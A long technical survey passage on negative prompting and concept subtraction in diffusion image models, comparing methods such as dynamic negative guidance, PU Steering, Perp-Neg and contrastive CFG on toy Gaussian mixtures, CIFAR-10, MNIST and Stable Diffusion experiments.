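Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the ordinary denoising steps and corrects for their error by running many samples together. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to combinations of diffusion models. The sampler starts with K images of pure noise, called particles, each with a log-weight of zero. It moves every particle one step along the combined score, as ordinary guidance would. It then adjusts each log-weight to correct for the difference between the distribution these moves produce and the intended distribution at that step.

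Each cycle ends with resampling. The sampler draws K particles from the current K, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so heavy particles tend to be copied and light ones to disappear. It then resets the weights and takes the next step. With exact scores and small steps, the population converges on the target distribution as K grows.

Skreta and colleagues derive the weights for classifier-free guidance. Putting the exponents of plain negative guidance, 1 + λ and −λ, into their formula gives the rate at which a log-weight grows:

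(σ_t²/2) · λ(1 + λ) · |s_t(x) − s_t(x|c)|²

Here σ_t sets how much noise the sampler adds at that stage, and s_t is a score at that noise level. The sampler has already computed both scores, so the weights take almost no extra computation. Nearly all the added computation comes from running K particles instead of one.

The rate is never negative, so resampling favours particles at points where the two models' scores differ most. In the bell-curve example, the difference grows with distance from zero, so the outer particles multiply and the population widens towards the target's variance of 4. The weights don't correct a badly placed target. For N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the two scores differ by the same amount everywhere, so all the weights stay equal and the population ends up at the same distant target as with ordinary guidance.

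In practice, resampling can fill a batch with copies of a few particles. Skreta and colleagues used the correctors for ordinary guidance in Stable Diffusion XL, on eight prompts that each asked for two objects in two different colours. The images in each batch came out nearly identical, so they ran 64 particles to get one usable image. The share of images that passed an automatic check of objects and colours rose from 0.16 to 0.27. When they scaled the weights down and resampled during only part of the process, the share was 0.28 and a batch of 1,024 particles gave about 16 distinct images, which is still 64 particles per image. Scaling down the weights also removes the guarantee that sampling reaches the exact target distribution. Their other main experiments concern molecules and physical systems, not removing concepts.

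Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026), in *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*, study how to keep the weights from growing out of control. Many ways of moving the particles lead to the same target, provided the weights compensate. Kim and colleagues vary how strongly the particles follow the combined score. They show that setting this strength to the reciprocal of the sum of the exponents cancels a term in the weights that could otherwise grow without limit. In plain negative guidance the exponents sum to 1, so the strength is also 1, which is the setting Skreta and colleagues already use.

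Some of their proofs allow negative exponents. If one exponent is positive and the rest are negative, then under mild conditions on the scores, the rate of weight growth has a lower limit but may not have an upper one. If the data are bounded, as pixel values are, the rate has both limits at every noise level above zero. This is because the difference between two scores is proportional to the difference between the models' predicted clean images, which can't exceed the pixel range. However, the limits widen indefinitely as the noise approaches zero, and the Stable Diffusion XL weights also varied most near the end of sampling.

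Kim and colleagues used only positive exponents in their main experiments, on molecules and Gaussian mixtures. Their setting clearly helped with a single model, but other settings often did better with three models and a noisy sampler. Adding more random motion also generally improved the results, but it requires more, smaller steps.

Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extend the weights to almost any formula that combines the models' densities, and they do test a form of subtraction:

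p_1(x) / (1 + C · p_2(x)), with C = 100

The target is p_1 multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so the previous section's limit on off-support samples applies to it. For two overlapping 2D Gaussians with exact scores, the samples closely matched the target. That comparison used 100,000 particles per model to map the whole density, and drawing individual samples takes far fewer.

Mattar and Freedman also trained one model on handwritten 1s and 6s and another on 1s and 7s. With 50 particles per model, subtracting the second model from the first weighted the 6s highest, then the 1s, then the 7s. They judged these results by eye because there was no known density to compare with. The log-weights differed by thousands, so practically all the probability sat on particles from one model. The method must also track every model's density along each particle's path. Even for 784-pixel images, this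 required random estimates of the derivatives and a cap on the log-densities.

### Subtracting densities

Adding noise to a quotient of densities does not generally give the quotient of the noised densities, because a quotient is not linear in the densities. The complement target at λ = 1 avoids this problem because it is proportional to a linear difference, p(x) − π·p(x|c), where π is the unwanted share of the base model's outputs. Adding noise to this difference gives exactly the same difference of the noised densities, so ordinary denoising reaches the target without extra steps or particles if the scores and p(c|x) are exact at every noise level. This is generally not true at other values of λ.

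Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, build a sampler on differences of this kind. Rectified flow is a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to data along nearly straight paths, with no randomness after the starting point. Their target, in the notation used here, is

(1 + α)·p(x) − α·p(x|c)

In this formula α multiplies a density, not a score, so it is not the subtraction strength λ. The sampler follows the base velocity plus a multiple of the difference between the two models' velocities. With r as the ratio of the dispreferred density to the base density at the current noise level, the multiple is

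αr / (1 + α − αr)

When α = π/(1 − π), the target equals the complement target at λ = 1, and the multiple becomes the posterior odds that Koulischer and colleagues use.

A larger α makes the target negative wherever the dispreferred density is high enough. No distribution can have negative density, but Liao and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the sampler's paths never enter the negative region and the sampled density matches the formula exactly everywhere the paths reach. The paths also miss a buffer zone around the negative region in which the formula is positive. The probability that the formula assigns to this zone equals the total size of the negative part. The sampled density never exceeds (1 + α)·p(x), so outputs that are rare under the base model stay rare for moderate α.

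The buffer can also remove wanted outputs. In the base model from the previous section, 90% of outputs follow N(0, 1) and the unwanted 10% follow N(4, 1). With α = 1/9, the sampler returns exactly N(0, 1). With α = 1, the formula becomes 1.8·N(0, 1) − 0.8·N(4, 1), which is negative above about 2.2. Paths in one dimension can't cross, so the sampler fills the line from the left until the probability adds up to 1, which happens at about 0.14. It therefore avoids the unwanted outputs but also discards nearly half of the wanted ones.

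This method samples from subtracted densities, not from the quotient, and it needs the ratio r at every step. Liao and colleagues estimate r either with a classifier trained on noisy examples or by tracking it along each path, and they suggest capping the multiple when the denominator gets close to zero. In a 2D test with the ratio known exactly, a constant multiple either left samples near the unwanted modes or, when strong, pushed them into areas where the wanted model had little probability. The varying multiple avoided both problems. In a maze-navigation test, they trained the dispreferred model on points inside the walls, and the planned routes stopped crossing walls while still covering a wide range of paths.

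### Errors in the learned scores

The guarantees above all assume exact scores. A trained network only approximates them, and its approximation is worst where training data were scarce, because errors there hardly affect its average loss. Soiffer and colleagues separated this problem from sampling error. They combined two Gaussians, each wide in a different direction, and divided by a shared background. By changing the background's width, they could place the target where training data were either plentiful or scarce. The table shows the distance between the samples and the true target (lower is better) for 1 and 256 particles. The learned scores come from networks trained on 10,000 examples.

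| Training data near the target | Noising and combining commute | Exact scores, 1 → 256 particles | Learned scores, 1 → 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Yes | 0.035 → 0.035 | 0.075 → 0.078 |
| Plentiful | No | 0.066 → 0.033 | 0.096 → 0.079 |
| Scarce | Yes | 0.112 → 0.114 | 0.395 → 2.821 |
| Scarce | No | 0.638 → 0.082 | 0.852 → 2.832 |

The Feynman-Kac correctors either help or make little difference when the scores are exact, but they make the result several times worse when the scores are learned and data is scarce. The third row shows why. Soiffer and colleagues prove that when factorised conditionals hold, the exact weights never change, because there is nothing to correct. Any differences in weight must then come from errors in the network, and resampling copies whichever particles those errors gave higher weights.

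Adding particles sometimes helps before it does damage. In a test with Gaussian mixtures and scarce data, going from 1 particle to 16 reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17, but 256 particles raised it again to 2.67. In a test on pictures of rooms, when couches and coffee tables rarely appeared together in the training data, the combined model never drew both with either 1 or 16 particles, and its images were badly warped.

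Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in such settings no method that changes only the sampling can efficiently reach the target. Their evidence comes from small examples, in which they subtract only a shared background, not an unwanted concept. But a strong negative prompt can create the same situation, because its quotient target may lie where neither model had much data. Kim and colleagues call this a limitation of the whole family of methods and suspect it is worse in high dimensions.

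Subtraction also magnifies errors in the two scores. If the base score has an error e and the dispreferred score an error e′, the combined score has an error of (1 + λ)e − λe′. If the errors are unrelated and equal in size, the combined error is typically √((1 + λ)² + λ²) times as large as either one, or about 2.2 times at λ = 1 and 10.6 times at λ = 7. Identical errors would mostly cancel, leaving e. This favours using one network for both predictions, as negative prompting does, over training a separate dispreferred model. Soiffer and colleagues found larger errors with separate networks than with a shared one.

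The location of the target matters even more. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the target is centred at −2λ, so raising λ moves it away from most training examples. Going from λ = 2 to λ = 3 raises the error multiplier only from 3.6 to 5, but it cuts the share of training examples beyond the target's centre from about 32 in a million to about one in a billion. The scores near the target are still accurate at high noise levels, because the noise spreads the training examples out, so the errors appear late in sampling, when the sampler is filling in detail.

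## Experiments in which the right answer is known

If the mathematics is right, strong plain subtraction should remove the unwanted outputs but also damage the wanted ones, while the complement target should remove only the unwanted ones. Researchers can measure the removal and the damage separately only if they know the correct distribution. They can calculate it exactly with a formula for a mixture of Gaussians, and approximate it closely for a labelled set of photographs by deleting those with one label.

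### Tracking p(c|x) during sampling

Koulischer and colleagues estimate p(c|x), the probability that x is unwanted, from quantities that the sampler has already computed. At each step, the base model and the dispreferred model both predict the mean of the next, slightly less noisy image, and the sampler then draws that image. If it lands closer to the dispreferred model's prediction, the estimate goes up:

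log p(c|x_new) = log p(c|x_old) − (|x_new − μ_c|² − |x_new − μ|²) / (2σ²)

Here μ is the base model's prediction, μ_c is the dispreferred model's prediction, and σ² is the variance of the fresh noise. This is Bayes' rule for a single Gaussian step. The new estimate determines the posterior odds, and therefore the guidance strength, for the next step. The method is called Dynamic Negative Guidance.

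Updates against a cat are larger than updates in favour of one, because a model trained only on cats predicts very badly when the emerging image is a truck, whereas a base model that can draw both predicts well in either case. To compensate, Koulischer and colleagues multiply each update by a constant τ of about 0.2 and sometimes add a small upward shift δ. They also clamp the estimate between a minimum and a maximum so that the odds stay finite.

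These constants need tuning. The estimate starts at 0.25 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and at 0.01 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Both have ten classes of roughly equal size, so the true frequency of any one class is about 0.1. The overall strength is about 5, compared with about 0.5 for plain negative guidance. On CIFAR-10, the low starting estimate still makes the initial push only about a tenth as strong as the plain one, and it grows only if the unwanted class starts to appear.

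The first test was a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with one mode to remove. With the exact p(c|x) and λ = 1, dynamic guidance gave the same distribution as ordinary guidance towards the wanted modes, as expected from the algebra. Plain negative guidance at the same strength missed the target distribution completely. To check how well the method tracks p(c|x), Koulischer and colleagues drew 100,000 samples without guidance and separated those that ended in the unwanted mode from the rest. In both groups, the average estimate stayed close to the exact value. They had chosen an unwanted mode far from the others, which makes tracking easier.

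A two-dimensional example with three points, one of them unwanted, helps explain the failure. The plain push is strong in unrelated places and weakest right next to the unwanted point, because p(c|x) is almost 1 there and hardly changes. Koulischer and colleagues caution that a failure in one dimension doesn't necessarily carry over to high-dimensional spaces. Natural images don't form a few well-separated clusters, and negative prompts have proved useful in practice.

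### Learning p(c|x) from a batch of samples

Dynamic guidance estimates p(c|x) from the history of a single image. In *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Hirohane Takagi and Masashi Sugiyama show that it is exact only with exact scores, infinitely many steps and a strength of 1. Their alternative, PU Steering, generates a batch of images together and trains a small classifier on the batch as it forms. "PU" stands for positive-unlabelled learning, which means training a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture. Each denoising step has four parts:

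1. **Propose.** The sampler moves every image one step, using any existing negative-guidance method.
2. **Refit.** It updates the classifier, with unwanted examples as positives and the current batch as unlabelled data.
3. **Reweight.** It multiplies each image's weight by the change in (1 − p(c|x))^λ, and by a correction for how far the proposal departed from the base model's own step.
4. **Resample.** It resamples the batch if a few images hold too much of the weight.

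The refitting needs no labelled examples of acceptable images. The base distribution is a mixture of unwanted and acceptable outputs, and π is the unwanted share. Subtracting π times the contribution of the positives (the unwanted examples) from that of the unlabelled data therefore leaves the contribution of the acceptable outputs. Guidance has already pushed the batch away from the base distribution, so the algorithm keeps a second set of weights to correct for this during training. The positives can be reference images. If there is only an unwanted prompt, the algorithm can reweight the same batch to imitate what the model produces from that prompt.

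Takagi and Sugiyama prove that, for any λ, the weighted batch converges to the complement target as the number of particles grows. The base distribution in this target is the one the pretrained sampler actually produces, so the theorem doesn't require exact scores. It does require the correct π and a family of classifiers that contains the true log-odds but isn't too large. It also assumes that p(c|x) stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and that the proposals include some of the base model's own steps, which keeps the weights bounded. The proof assumes the classifier is trained on a separate batch from the one being weighted, while the practical algorithm uses one batch for both.

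### Twelve modes, three of them unwanted

Takagi and Sugiyama tested the methods on a three-dimensional mixture of 12 Gaussians, three of which were unwanted. They ran 50 trials with different random layouts, drawing 1,024 samples in 100 steps per trial. They used exact scores, so errors in a trained network could not affect the comparison. The ideal sampler in the table below follows the true score of the nine wanted Gaussians.

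Leak is the average of the true p(c|x) over the samples. The distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance between generated samples and samples from the correct distribution when the two sets are paired to make it as small as possible.

| Method | Leak | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal sampler | 0.012 | 1.5 |
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Plain subtraction, strength 0.1 | 0.193 | 2.7 |
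| Plain subtraction, strength 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Plain subtraction, strength 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic guidance, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic guidance, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 0.012 | 1.8 |

Plain subtraction at strength 1 has a nearly ideal leak, but its distance is almost six times that of no guidance. In the trial that Takagi and Sugiyama plot, it removed the unwanted modes and most of the wanted ones, leaving samples on only a few of the nine.

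The average distance of 20.5 is too large to come from lost modes alone. The 12 modes lie roughly on a ring of radius 10, so moving every sample into a single wanted mode would give a distance of about 14. Some samples must therefore lie well outside the ring. At strength 3, the leak rounds to zero and the distance is 102, about ten times the ring's radius. These distant samples are the off-support samples expected under the quotient target, and they count as successes under the leak measure.

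Weak subtraction helped a little. At strength 0.1, it removed about a quarter of the leak and brought the samples closer to the correct distribution. By strength 0.5, the samples were considerably farther from that distribution than samples generated without guidance.

Dynamic guidance has a much milder trade-off. At strength 1 it almost matches the ideal distance, and is slightly closer than PU Steering, but its leak is about four times the ideal. Doubling the strength nearly removes the excess leak but more than doubles the distance. Taking smaller steps also reduces the leak. In a separate set of 15 trials at strength 1, going from 100 to 2,000 steps cut it from 0.053 to 0.020, compared with 0.011 for the ideal sampler. Setting τ to 0.2, as in the image experiments, gave worse results here, with a leak of 0.105 and a distance of 2.1. Shrinking the updates may steady the estimate when the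 networks are imperfect, but it discards information when the scores are exact.

PU Steering had the same leak as the ideal sampler, and its distance was within one standard deviation of the ideal sampler's. Takagi and Sugiyama attribute the remaining gap to resampling, which leaves slightly too many samples in some modes and too few in others. In another 15 trials, batch size barely affected the leak, which averaged 0.009 with 64 particles and 0.008 with 1,024.

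This good result doesn't quite confirm the theorem, because the experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions. The true π was 0.25, but the classifier used a value that fell from 0.15 to about 0.02 during sampling. Also, in a mixture of Gaussians, p(c|x) comes arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. The classifier was good at ranking samples by how likely they were to be unwanted, but the gradient of its estimate was only weakly aligned with the true gradient. Reweighting and resampling evidently made up for much of this.

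*Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder test, in which 40 Gaussian modes are divided between a base model and a dispreferred model, with some modes belonging to both. The correct output consists of the modes that only the base model has. In the paper's plots, dynamic guidance cleared several unwanted regions but displaced some wanted modes. Plain subtraction left substantial probability near the unwanted modes, unlike in the 12-mode test. This may be because the dispreferred model here also covers modes that the base model lacks, so its score can point towards places that are irrelevant to the base model's output. The paper gives no distances for this test, so the comparison is based on the plots.

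### Removing one class of images

For their image tests, Koulischer and colleagues took a model of all ten classes and subtracted a model trained on one. They used a classifier to count how many outputs still belonged to the removed class. They measured class balance by comparing the outputs' class histogram with an ideal one, which is zero for the removed class and equal for the other nine. They also computed FID between 10,240 generated images and the training images without the removed class.

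They repeated this for the digits 0 to 3 in MNIST and for planes, cars, birds and cats in CIFAR-10, varying the guidance strength each time. When removal was nearly complete, dynamic guidance had better class balance and FID than both plain negative guidance and Schramowski and colleagues' Safe Latent Diffusion. When removal was weaker, the order could change. For example, when planes still made up 3% of the images, down from 10%, Safe Latent Diffusion could reach a better FID, possibly because it edits only parts of an image.

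Dynamic guidance still distorted the balance of the remaining digits somewhat. After it removed the zeros from MNIST, there were too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a zero, and too few 2s and 5s, which look more like one. The exact complement target would keep the nine remaining digits in their original proportions, apart from a few ambiguous digits. This is a mild form of the quotient's tendency to favour whatever is least like the unwanted content.

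Wang and colleagues repeated the removal of planes and cars with their own sampler. Its target is the base model's density multiplied by a soft gate, which is close to 1 where that density is well above the dispreferred model's and close to 0 where it is well below. Sequential Monte Carlo then corrects the sampling. For both classes, the sampler gave a better trade-off between removal and quality than dynamic guidance. Wang and colleagues argue that dynamic guidance suppresses too much near the boundary between wanted and unwanted images.

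Plain subtraction can still score higher when the test only checks whether the unwanted feature is gone. In *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026) tested requests of the form "not c" on coloured digits and rendered 3D shapes. Without guidance, 90.0% of the digits and 87.5% of the shapes already complied. Constant subtraction raised these rates to 99.5% and 98.7%, while weighting the subtraction by the posterior odds raised them to 96.5% and 96.4%. A sampler that drew the same acceptable digit every time would score 100% on compliance, so this score can't measure the damage that the distance revealed in the 12-mode test.

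PU Steering is harder to run on images. For CIFAR-10, Takagi and Sugiyama used batches of 128 images and 200 reference photographs for each unwanted class. Their proposals came from Safe Denoiser, a method that pushes images away from reference examples. With 3,072 numbers per image, the correction for the proposal varies too much for a batch of 128, so they dropped it from the weights. They also switched to an ordinary classifier loss, which treats the batch as examples of acceptable images. The exactness theorem does not cover these runs.

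They still improved on the method that supplied the proposals. At a moderate strength, Safe Denoiser alone left planes in 4.78% of images, with an FID of 20.75. Increasing its strength lowered the share to 2.95% but raised the FID to 45.96. Adding the classifier and resampling at the moderate strength lowered the share to 3.50% with an FID of 24.65, a similar reduction with a much smaller rise in FID. The classifier that counted the planes has a test accuracy of about 95%, so some of the images counted as planes may show birds or ships.

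Removing several classes at once was less successful. Planes, cars, ships and trucks make up four of the ten classes, and 27.6% of images still showed them with Safe Denoiser alone. PU Steering lowered this to 19.9% at λ = 1, still about half the original share. At λ = 2 the average was 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between batches. After resampling, the final 128 images in these batches came from only about 56 distinct ancestors.

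### Prompts without a labelled answer

Nobody knows the correct distribution of a text-to-image model's outputs for "an English breakfast without eggs", but a negative prompt unrelated to the picture shouldn't change it. Koulischer and colleagues built a test on this with Stable Diffusion 2. With help from ChatGPT, they wrote five prompts that imply certain objects without naming them, and paired each with a related and an unrelated negative prompt. For the breakfast, the related one was "Egg, sausage" and the unrelated one was "The view of a skyline".

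They generated images with and without guidance from the same starting noise, and measured the similarity of each pair using CLIP. Their score is the similarity under an unrelated negative prompt minus the similarity under a related one, so a method scores well if it changes the image only when the negative prompt is related. Dynamic guidance scored 0.052 on average and plain negative prompting 0.007, although the five individual scores they list for plain prompting average 0.012. With the unrelated prompt, the strength of dynamic guidance fell almost to zero, while plain prompting still changed the image. For example, plain prompting with the unrelated negative prompt "Kids playing football" removed all the people from a medieval feast, probably because of the word "kids".

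The test is small, and Koulischer and colleagues tuned the constants separately for each prompt. As they acknowledge, they also didn't check whether the eggs were gone. A method could score well by making irrelevant changes under the related prompt.

Wang and colleagues partly filled this gap by rerunning the five prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scoring the results by their similarity to the wanted prompt minus their similarity to the negative one. They tuned every method for this score. Plain prompting and dynamic guidance both scored 0.1465 overall, while the group's own sampler scored 0.1666. With related negative prompts, plain prompting removed more of the unwanted content than dynamic guidance (similarity to the negative prompt was 0.147 against 0.177) but also lost more of the wanted content (similarity to the wanted prompt was 0.248 against 0.276).

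Open-ended harm is even further from these tests. In class removal, the unwanted thing is one label among ten, with a known frequency and thousands of examples to define it, and it is clear whether an image shows a plane. "Harmful" has no such set of examples, and people disagree about borderline cases such as medical illustrations. The unwanted share of outputs in these tests also ranges from about 10% to 40%, while an attacker looks for prompts that make it close to 100%. Takagi and Sugiyama note that avoidance is hard to evaluate in general, because without a labelled dataset there is no reference distribution for "everything else".

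For the test on Van Gogh's style, the researchers approximated the right answer. The prompt describes a painting of a café terrace at night under a starry sky, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 often paints in his style. They generated 8,192 images without avoidance and kept the quarter that a style detector rated least like Van Gogh. FID to this reference set measures how much a method distorts the scene, and the detector's average score gives the avoided-style rate. The oracle floor comes from filtering a second, independent pool of images in the same way.

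| Method | Avoided-style rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 0.409 | 60.98 |
| Plain subtraction, strength with the best FID | 0.224 | 82.75 |
| Dynamic guidance, strength with the best FID | 0.303 | 44.88 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, as used for the proposals | 0.317 | 41.82 |
| PU Steering, 64 particles | 0.276 | 33.46 |
| PU Steering, 128 particles | 0.235 | 28.10 |
| Oracle floor | 0.238 | 18.52 |

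The results follow the same pattern as in the 12-mode test. Plain subtraction removes the style most thoroughly, but its images are further from the reference set than images made without trying to avoid the style. They have washed-out colours and distorted shapes. The choice of formula may partly explain this. A separate subtracted term had little effect next to the ordinary guidance, so Takagi and Sugiyama replaced the empty prompt with the Van Gogh prompt, as most image software does. At a guidance scale of 7.5, a common setting, that formula gave a rate of 0.280 and an FID of 97.35.

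PU Steering reaches the oracle floor for style but not for FID. The same detector selected the reference set and measured the rate, so any quirks in the detector affect both. These runs also omit the proposal correction, as the CIFAR-10 runs did, and limit how much the weights can vary.

The method needs a large batch. All 128 particles become finished images, so it wastes little computation when the user wants many images, but a user who wants only one must still generate 128. Halving the batch loses much of the improvement in style. Resampling also makes some images in a batch start as copies of the same particle, so Takagi and Sugiyama stop resampling after 70% of the steps to give the copies time to diverge.

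## How negative prompts act inside image generators

Most image software makes one image and subtracts the negative prompt's prediction at a fixed strength, without estimating p(c|x) or running a batch of 128 candidates. This removes some things cleanly, misses others and sometimes ruins the picture. Several groups have studied the sampling process to find out why.

### When the subtraction takes effect

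In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps and the default formula, which replaces the empty prompt with the negative one. They examined the cross-attention layers, which pass information from the prompt's words to patches of the image. For each word, these layers produce a map of how strongly each patch draws on that word. Ban and colleagues averaged the maps over layers but kept the steps separate, to see when a word first affects the right part of the image.

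The attention map for "glasses" settled on the woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. The network computes the positive and negative predictions separately from the same noisy image, and they interact only through the subtraction, so a negative "glasses" has no face to act on until the positive prompt has produced one.

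To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues divided the strength of the negative word's map by that of the most closely related positive word. For the negative word "glasses", for example, the positive word was "woman". They tested ten prompt pairs with ten random seeds. For nouns, the ratio peaked at step 5 and then fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives, it levelled off around step 10, because the object they describe, such as a coin for "rusty", has to form first.

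They argue that negative prompts remove objects by cancellation. Once the predictions for the positive and negative prompts contain the same object in the same place, subtracting one from the other leaves little of it. In an image where a potted plant was removed, the negative prompt's map reached the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In a failed attempt, the map reached the object's location only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and the subtraction changed only small details. These examples fit the explanation, but a few maps can't establish that the late arrival caused the failure.

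Subtracting too early can have the opposite of the intended effect, which Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. In one example, the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but drew them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps. Subtracting an object's features from a blank background leaves a pattern in its shape, which the positive prediction then builds on. Continued subtraction suppresses the object, but if the subtraction stops after a few steps, the object can appear.

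Ban and colleagues tested part of this explanation on five prompt pairs with ten seeds each. Applying the negative prompt did increase the part of the positive prediction that pointed towards the unwanted object. They also found that predictions at consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% over the first 25 steps, and concluded that the push towards the object persists after the subtraction ends. This second finding is weaker evidence, because the image contains almost the same noise from one step to the next and any good noise predictor would therefore give similar outputs.

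The best time to start is therefore after the layout has formed but before the object is complete. In one test by Ban and colleagues, removing an object took about 10 steps when subtraction began at step 1, and about 4 when it began at step 6. Starting after step 11 didn't remove the object. They settled on subtracting from step 5 to step 15. Weighting the subtraction by the posterior odds also keeps it weak early on, as long as the unwanted content is rare.

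They then compared subtraction within this window to subtraction at every step, using 1,000 captions from each of six datasets and five seeds per caption. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, listed the objects in each picture and judged whether a chosen object was gone. Subtraction at every step removed the object in 63.5% of cases, and subtraction within the window removed it in 54.2%. (The caption of the results table reverses these figures, but the paper's ratio of the two rates, 85.4%, fits only this reading.) In 83% of comparisons, GPT-4V judged the image made with the window to be closer to the original.

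That trade-off may suit someone who wants to delete a lamp from a picture they otherwise like. It probably doesn't suit a safety system, because it lowers the removal rate by nine percentage points to preserve a picture that may not be worth preserving. Even subtraction at every step left more than a third of these ordinary objects in place.

### When the two prompts overlap

The cancellation that removes an unwanted object can also remove one the user wants. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (Armandpour, Sadeghian et al., 2023) shows images in which an armchair, a crown or a horse disappears because the negative prompt mentions it, even though the user wanted to exclude only some attribute of it. The usual formula for combining prompts assumes that the prompts are independent of each other given the image, which is false when they share a subject.

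Their method, Perp-Neg, subtracts only the part of the negative direction that is perpendicular to the positive one. Write P = s(x|p) − s(x) for the direction of the wanted prompt and N = s(x|n) − s(x) for that of the negative prompt. The sampler follows

s(x) + g·P − λ·(N − [(P·N)/|P|²]·P)

The term in square brackets measures how much of P N contains. Removing that amount from N leaves a vector at right angles to P, so subtracting that vector can't weaken the push towards the wanted prompt.

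As an invented example in two dimensions, let the first number stand for "more like an armchair" and the second for "more like leather". The wanted prompt is "an armchair", with P = (3, 0), and the negative prompt is "a leather armchair", with N = (2, 2). Then P·N = 6 and |P|² = 9, so the shared part is (6/9)·(3, 0) = (2, 0) and the perpendicular part is (0, 2). With g = 1, the combined directions are:

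| λ | Plain subtraction | Perp-Neg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −2) | (3, −2) |
| 2 | (−1, −4) | (3, −4) |

At λ = 2, plain subtraction pushes the image away from armchairs altogether. Perp-Neg pushes just as hard against leather and keeps the armchair.

The perpendicular rule is a geometric heuristic. Two prompts can be statistically independent even if their directions are not at right angles, and the perpendicular part can still grow without limit as λ rises, so the model can still produce off-support samples. Armandpour and colleagues developed the method to remove unwanted attributes, then extended it to control viewpoint. Image models asked for the back of a peacock tend to draw the front, and 3D generators built on them can produce animals with several faces.

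Perp-Neg protects the wanted prompt, which can be a drawback for safety. If the user asks for a nude and the negative prompt is "nudity", N points almost the same way as P. With P = (3, 0) and N = (2.9, 0.3), Perp-Neg discards the 2.9 that is parallel to P and subtracts only the perpendicular 0.3. The method therefore suits cases where the unwanted content is incidental to the request, and does very little when the user asks for that content directly.

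### Limiting the push

Plain subtraction also pushes hard on images unrelated to the negative prompt, which overlap doesn't explain. *Contrastive CFG* (Chang, Chung and Ye, 2024) attributes this to an objective with no limit. Ordinary guidance can be written as reducing the squared distance between the current prediction and the prompt's prediction, which can't go below zero. Subtraction reverses the sign, so it increases that distance, which has no upper limit. In terms of probabilities, this reversal inverts the classifier, which gives the quotient target.

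Chang and colleagues replace this objective with a contrastive loss, borrowed from a technique that trains a model to tell real data from noise. Here the loss measures how easily a proposed denoising step could be mistaken for one made under the unwanted prompt. Its gradient is the usual difference between predictions multiplied by

2 / (1 + exp(k·d²))

where d is the distance between the two noise predictions and k is a constant, set to 0.2 in the class-removal tests. The multiplier is 1 when the predictions agree and approaches 0 as they diverge. With k = 0.2, the push has a size of 0.90 at d = 1, 1.24 at d = 2, 0.85 at d = 3 and 0.07 at d = 5. Plain subtraction at the same strength would push by 1, 2, 3 and 5.

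Limiting the push is weaker than limiting the target distribution. For the two bell curves N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the predictions differ by the same amount everywhere at a given noise level. The multiplier is therefore the same everywhere, and the method amounts to plain subtraction at a lower strength. Limiting the push also doesn't strengthen it when p(c|x) is close to 1, where the two predictions nearly agree, whereas posterior odds do.

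Chang and colleagues argue that using posterior odds removes too little. They illustrate this with three clusters of points, two all blue and one a mixture of blue and red. When the goal was to avoid red, dynamic guidance left about half of the mixed cluster, while the contrastive method removed all of it. But half of that cluster was blue, so the complement target at λ = 1 also leaves half. The disagreement is about which outputs should be removed. Their argument is more persuasive for text prompts. Thousands of descriptions can fit the same picture, so p(c|x) may be low for any one description c even if the picture plainly shows c.

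In a larger test, GPT-4 deleted one object from each of 10,000 image captions, and that object became the negative prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated images from the shortened captions, and GPT-4 scored the images from 0 to 1 for how well they matched each prompt.

| Method | FID | Match to wanted prompt | Match to negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.6 | 0.843 | 0.301 |
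| Plain subtraction | 21.1 | 0.788 | 0.148 |
| Contrastive | 20.0 | 0.829 | 0.153 |

The contrastive method removed almost as much as plain subtraction and did about a quarter as much damage to the wanted prompt. This comparison didn't include dynamic guidance, but four smaller ones did, with 100 images each. In one of them, dynamic guidance lowered the match to the negative prompt only from 0.94 to 0.87, while the contrastive method lowered it to 0.03. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to dynamic guidance, because Chang and colleagues used the constants provided by its developers, Koulischer and colleagues, who tuned them separately for each prompt in their own tests.

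Chang and colleagues also suggest why plain subtraction works better in large text-to-image models than in toy examples. These models learn their distributions imperfectly, and their raw samples are poor without sharpening. Even an unbounded push away from the negative prompt can therefore improve an image, up to a point.

### Generators that work in a few steps

All these methods need two predictions of the whole image at every step, one wanted and one unwanted. Many newer generators can't use such a pair. Developers speed them up by distillation, training a network to reproduce in one to eight steps what a slower model does in dozens. These fast models normally run without guidance and make only one prediction per step. The image model Flux-Dev still takes 25 steps, but it also lacks the usual two-prediction guidance.

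The two-prediction formula usually fails on a fast model. With many small steps, the two predictions stay close together, and their difference shows which way to adjust the image. With four steps, each prediction is close to a complete picture, and the two pictures can have different layouts. Subtracting one from the other then produces artefacts. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) gives an example from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo at four steps, with a Canadian winter landscape as the prompt and "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed and the trees became oversaturated.

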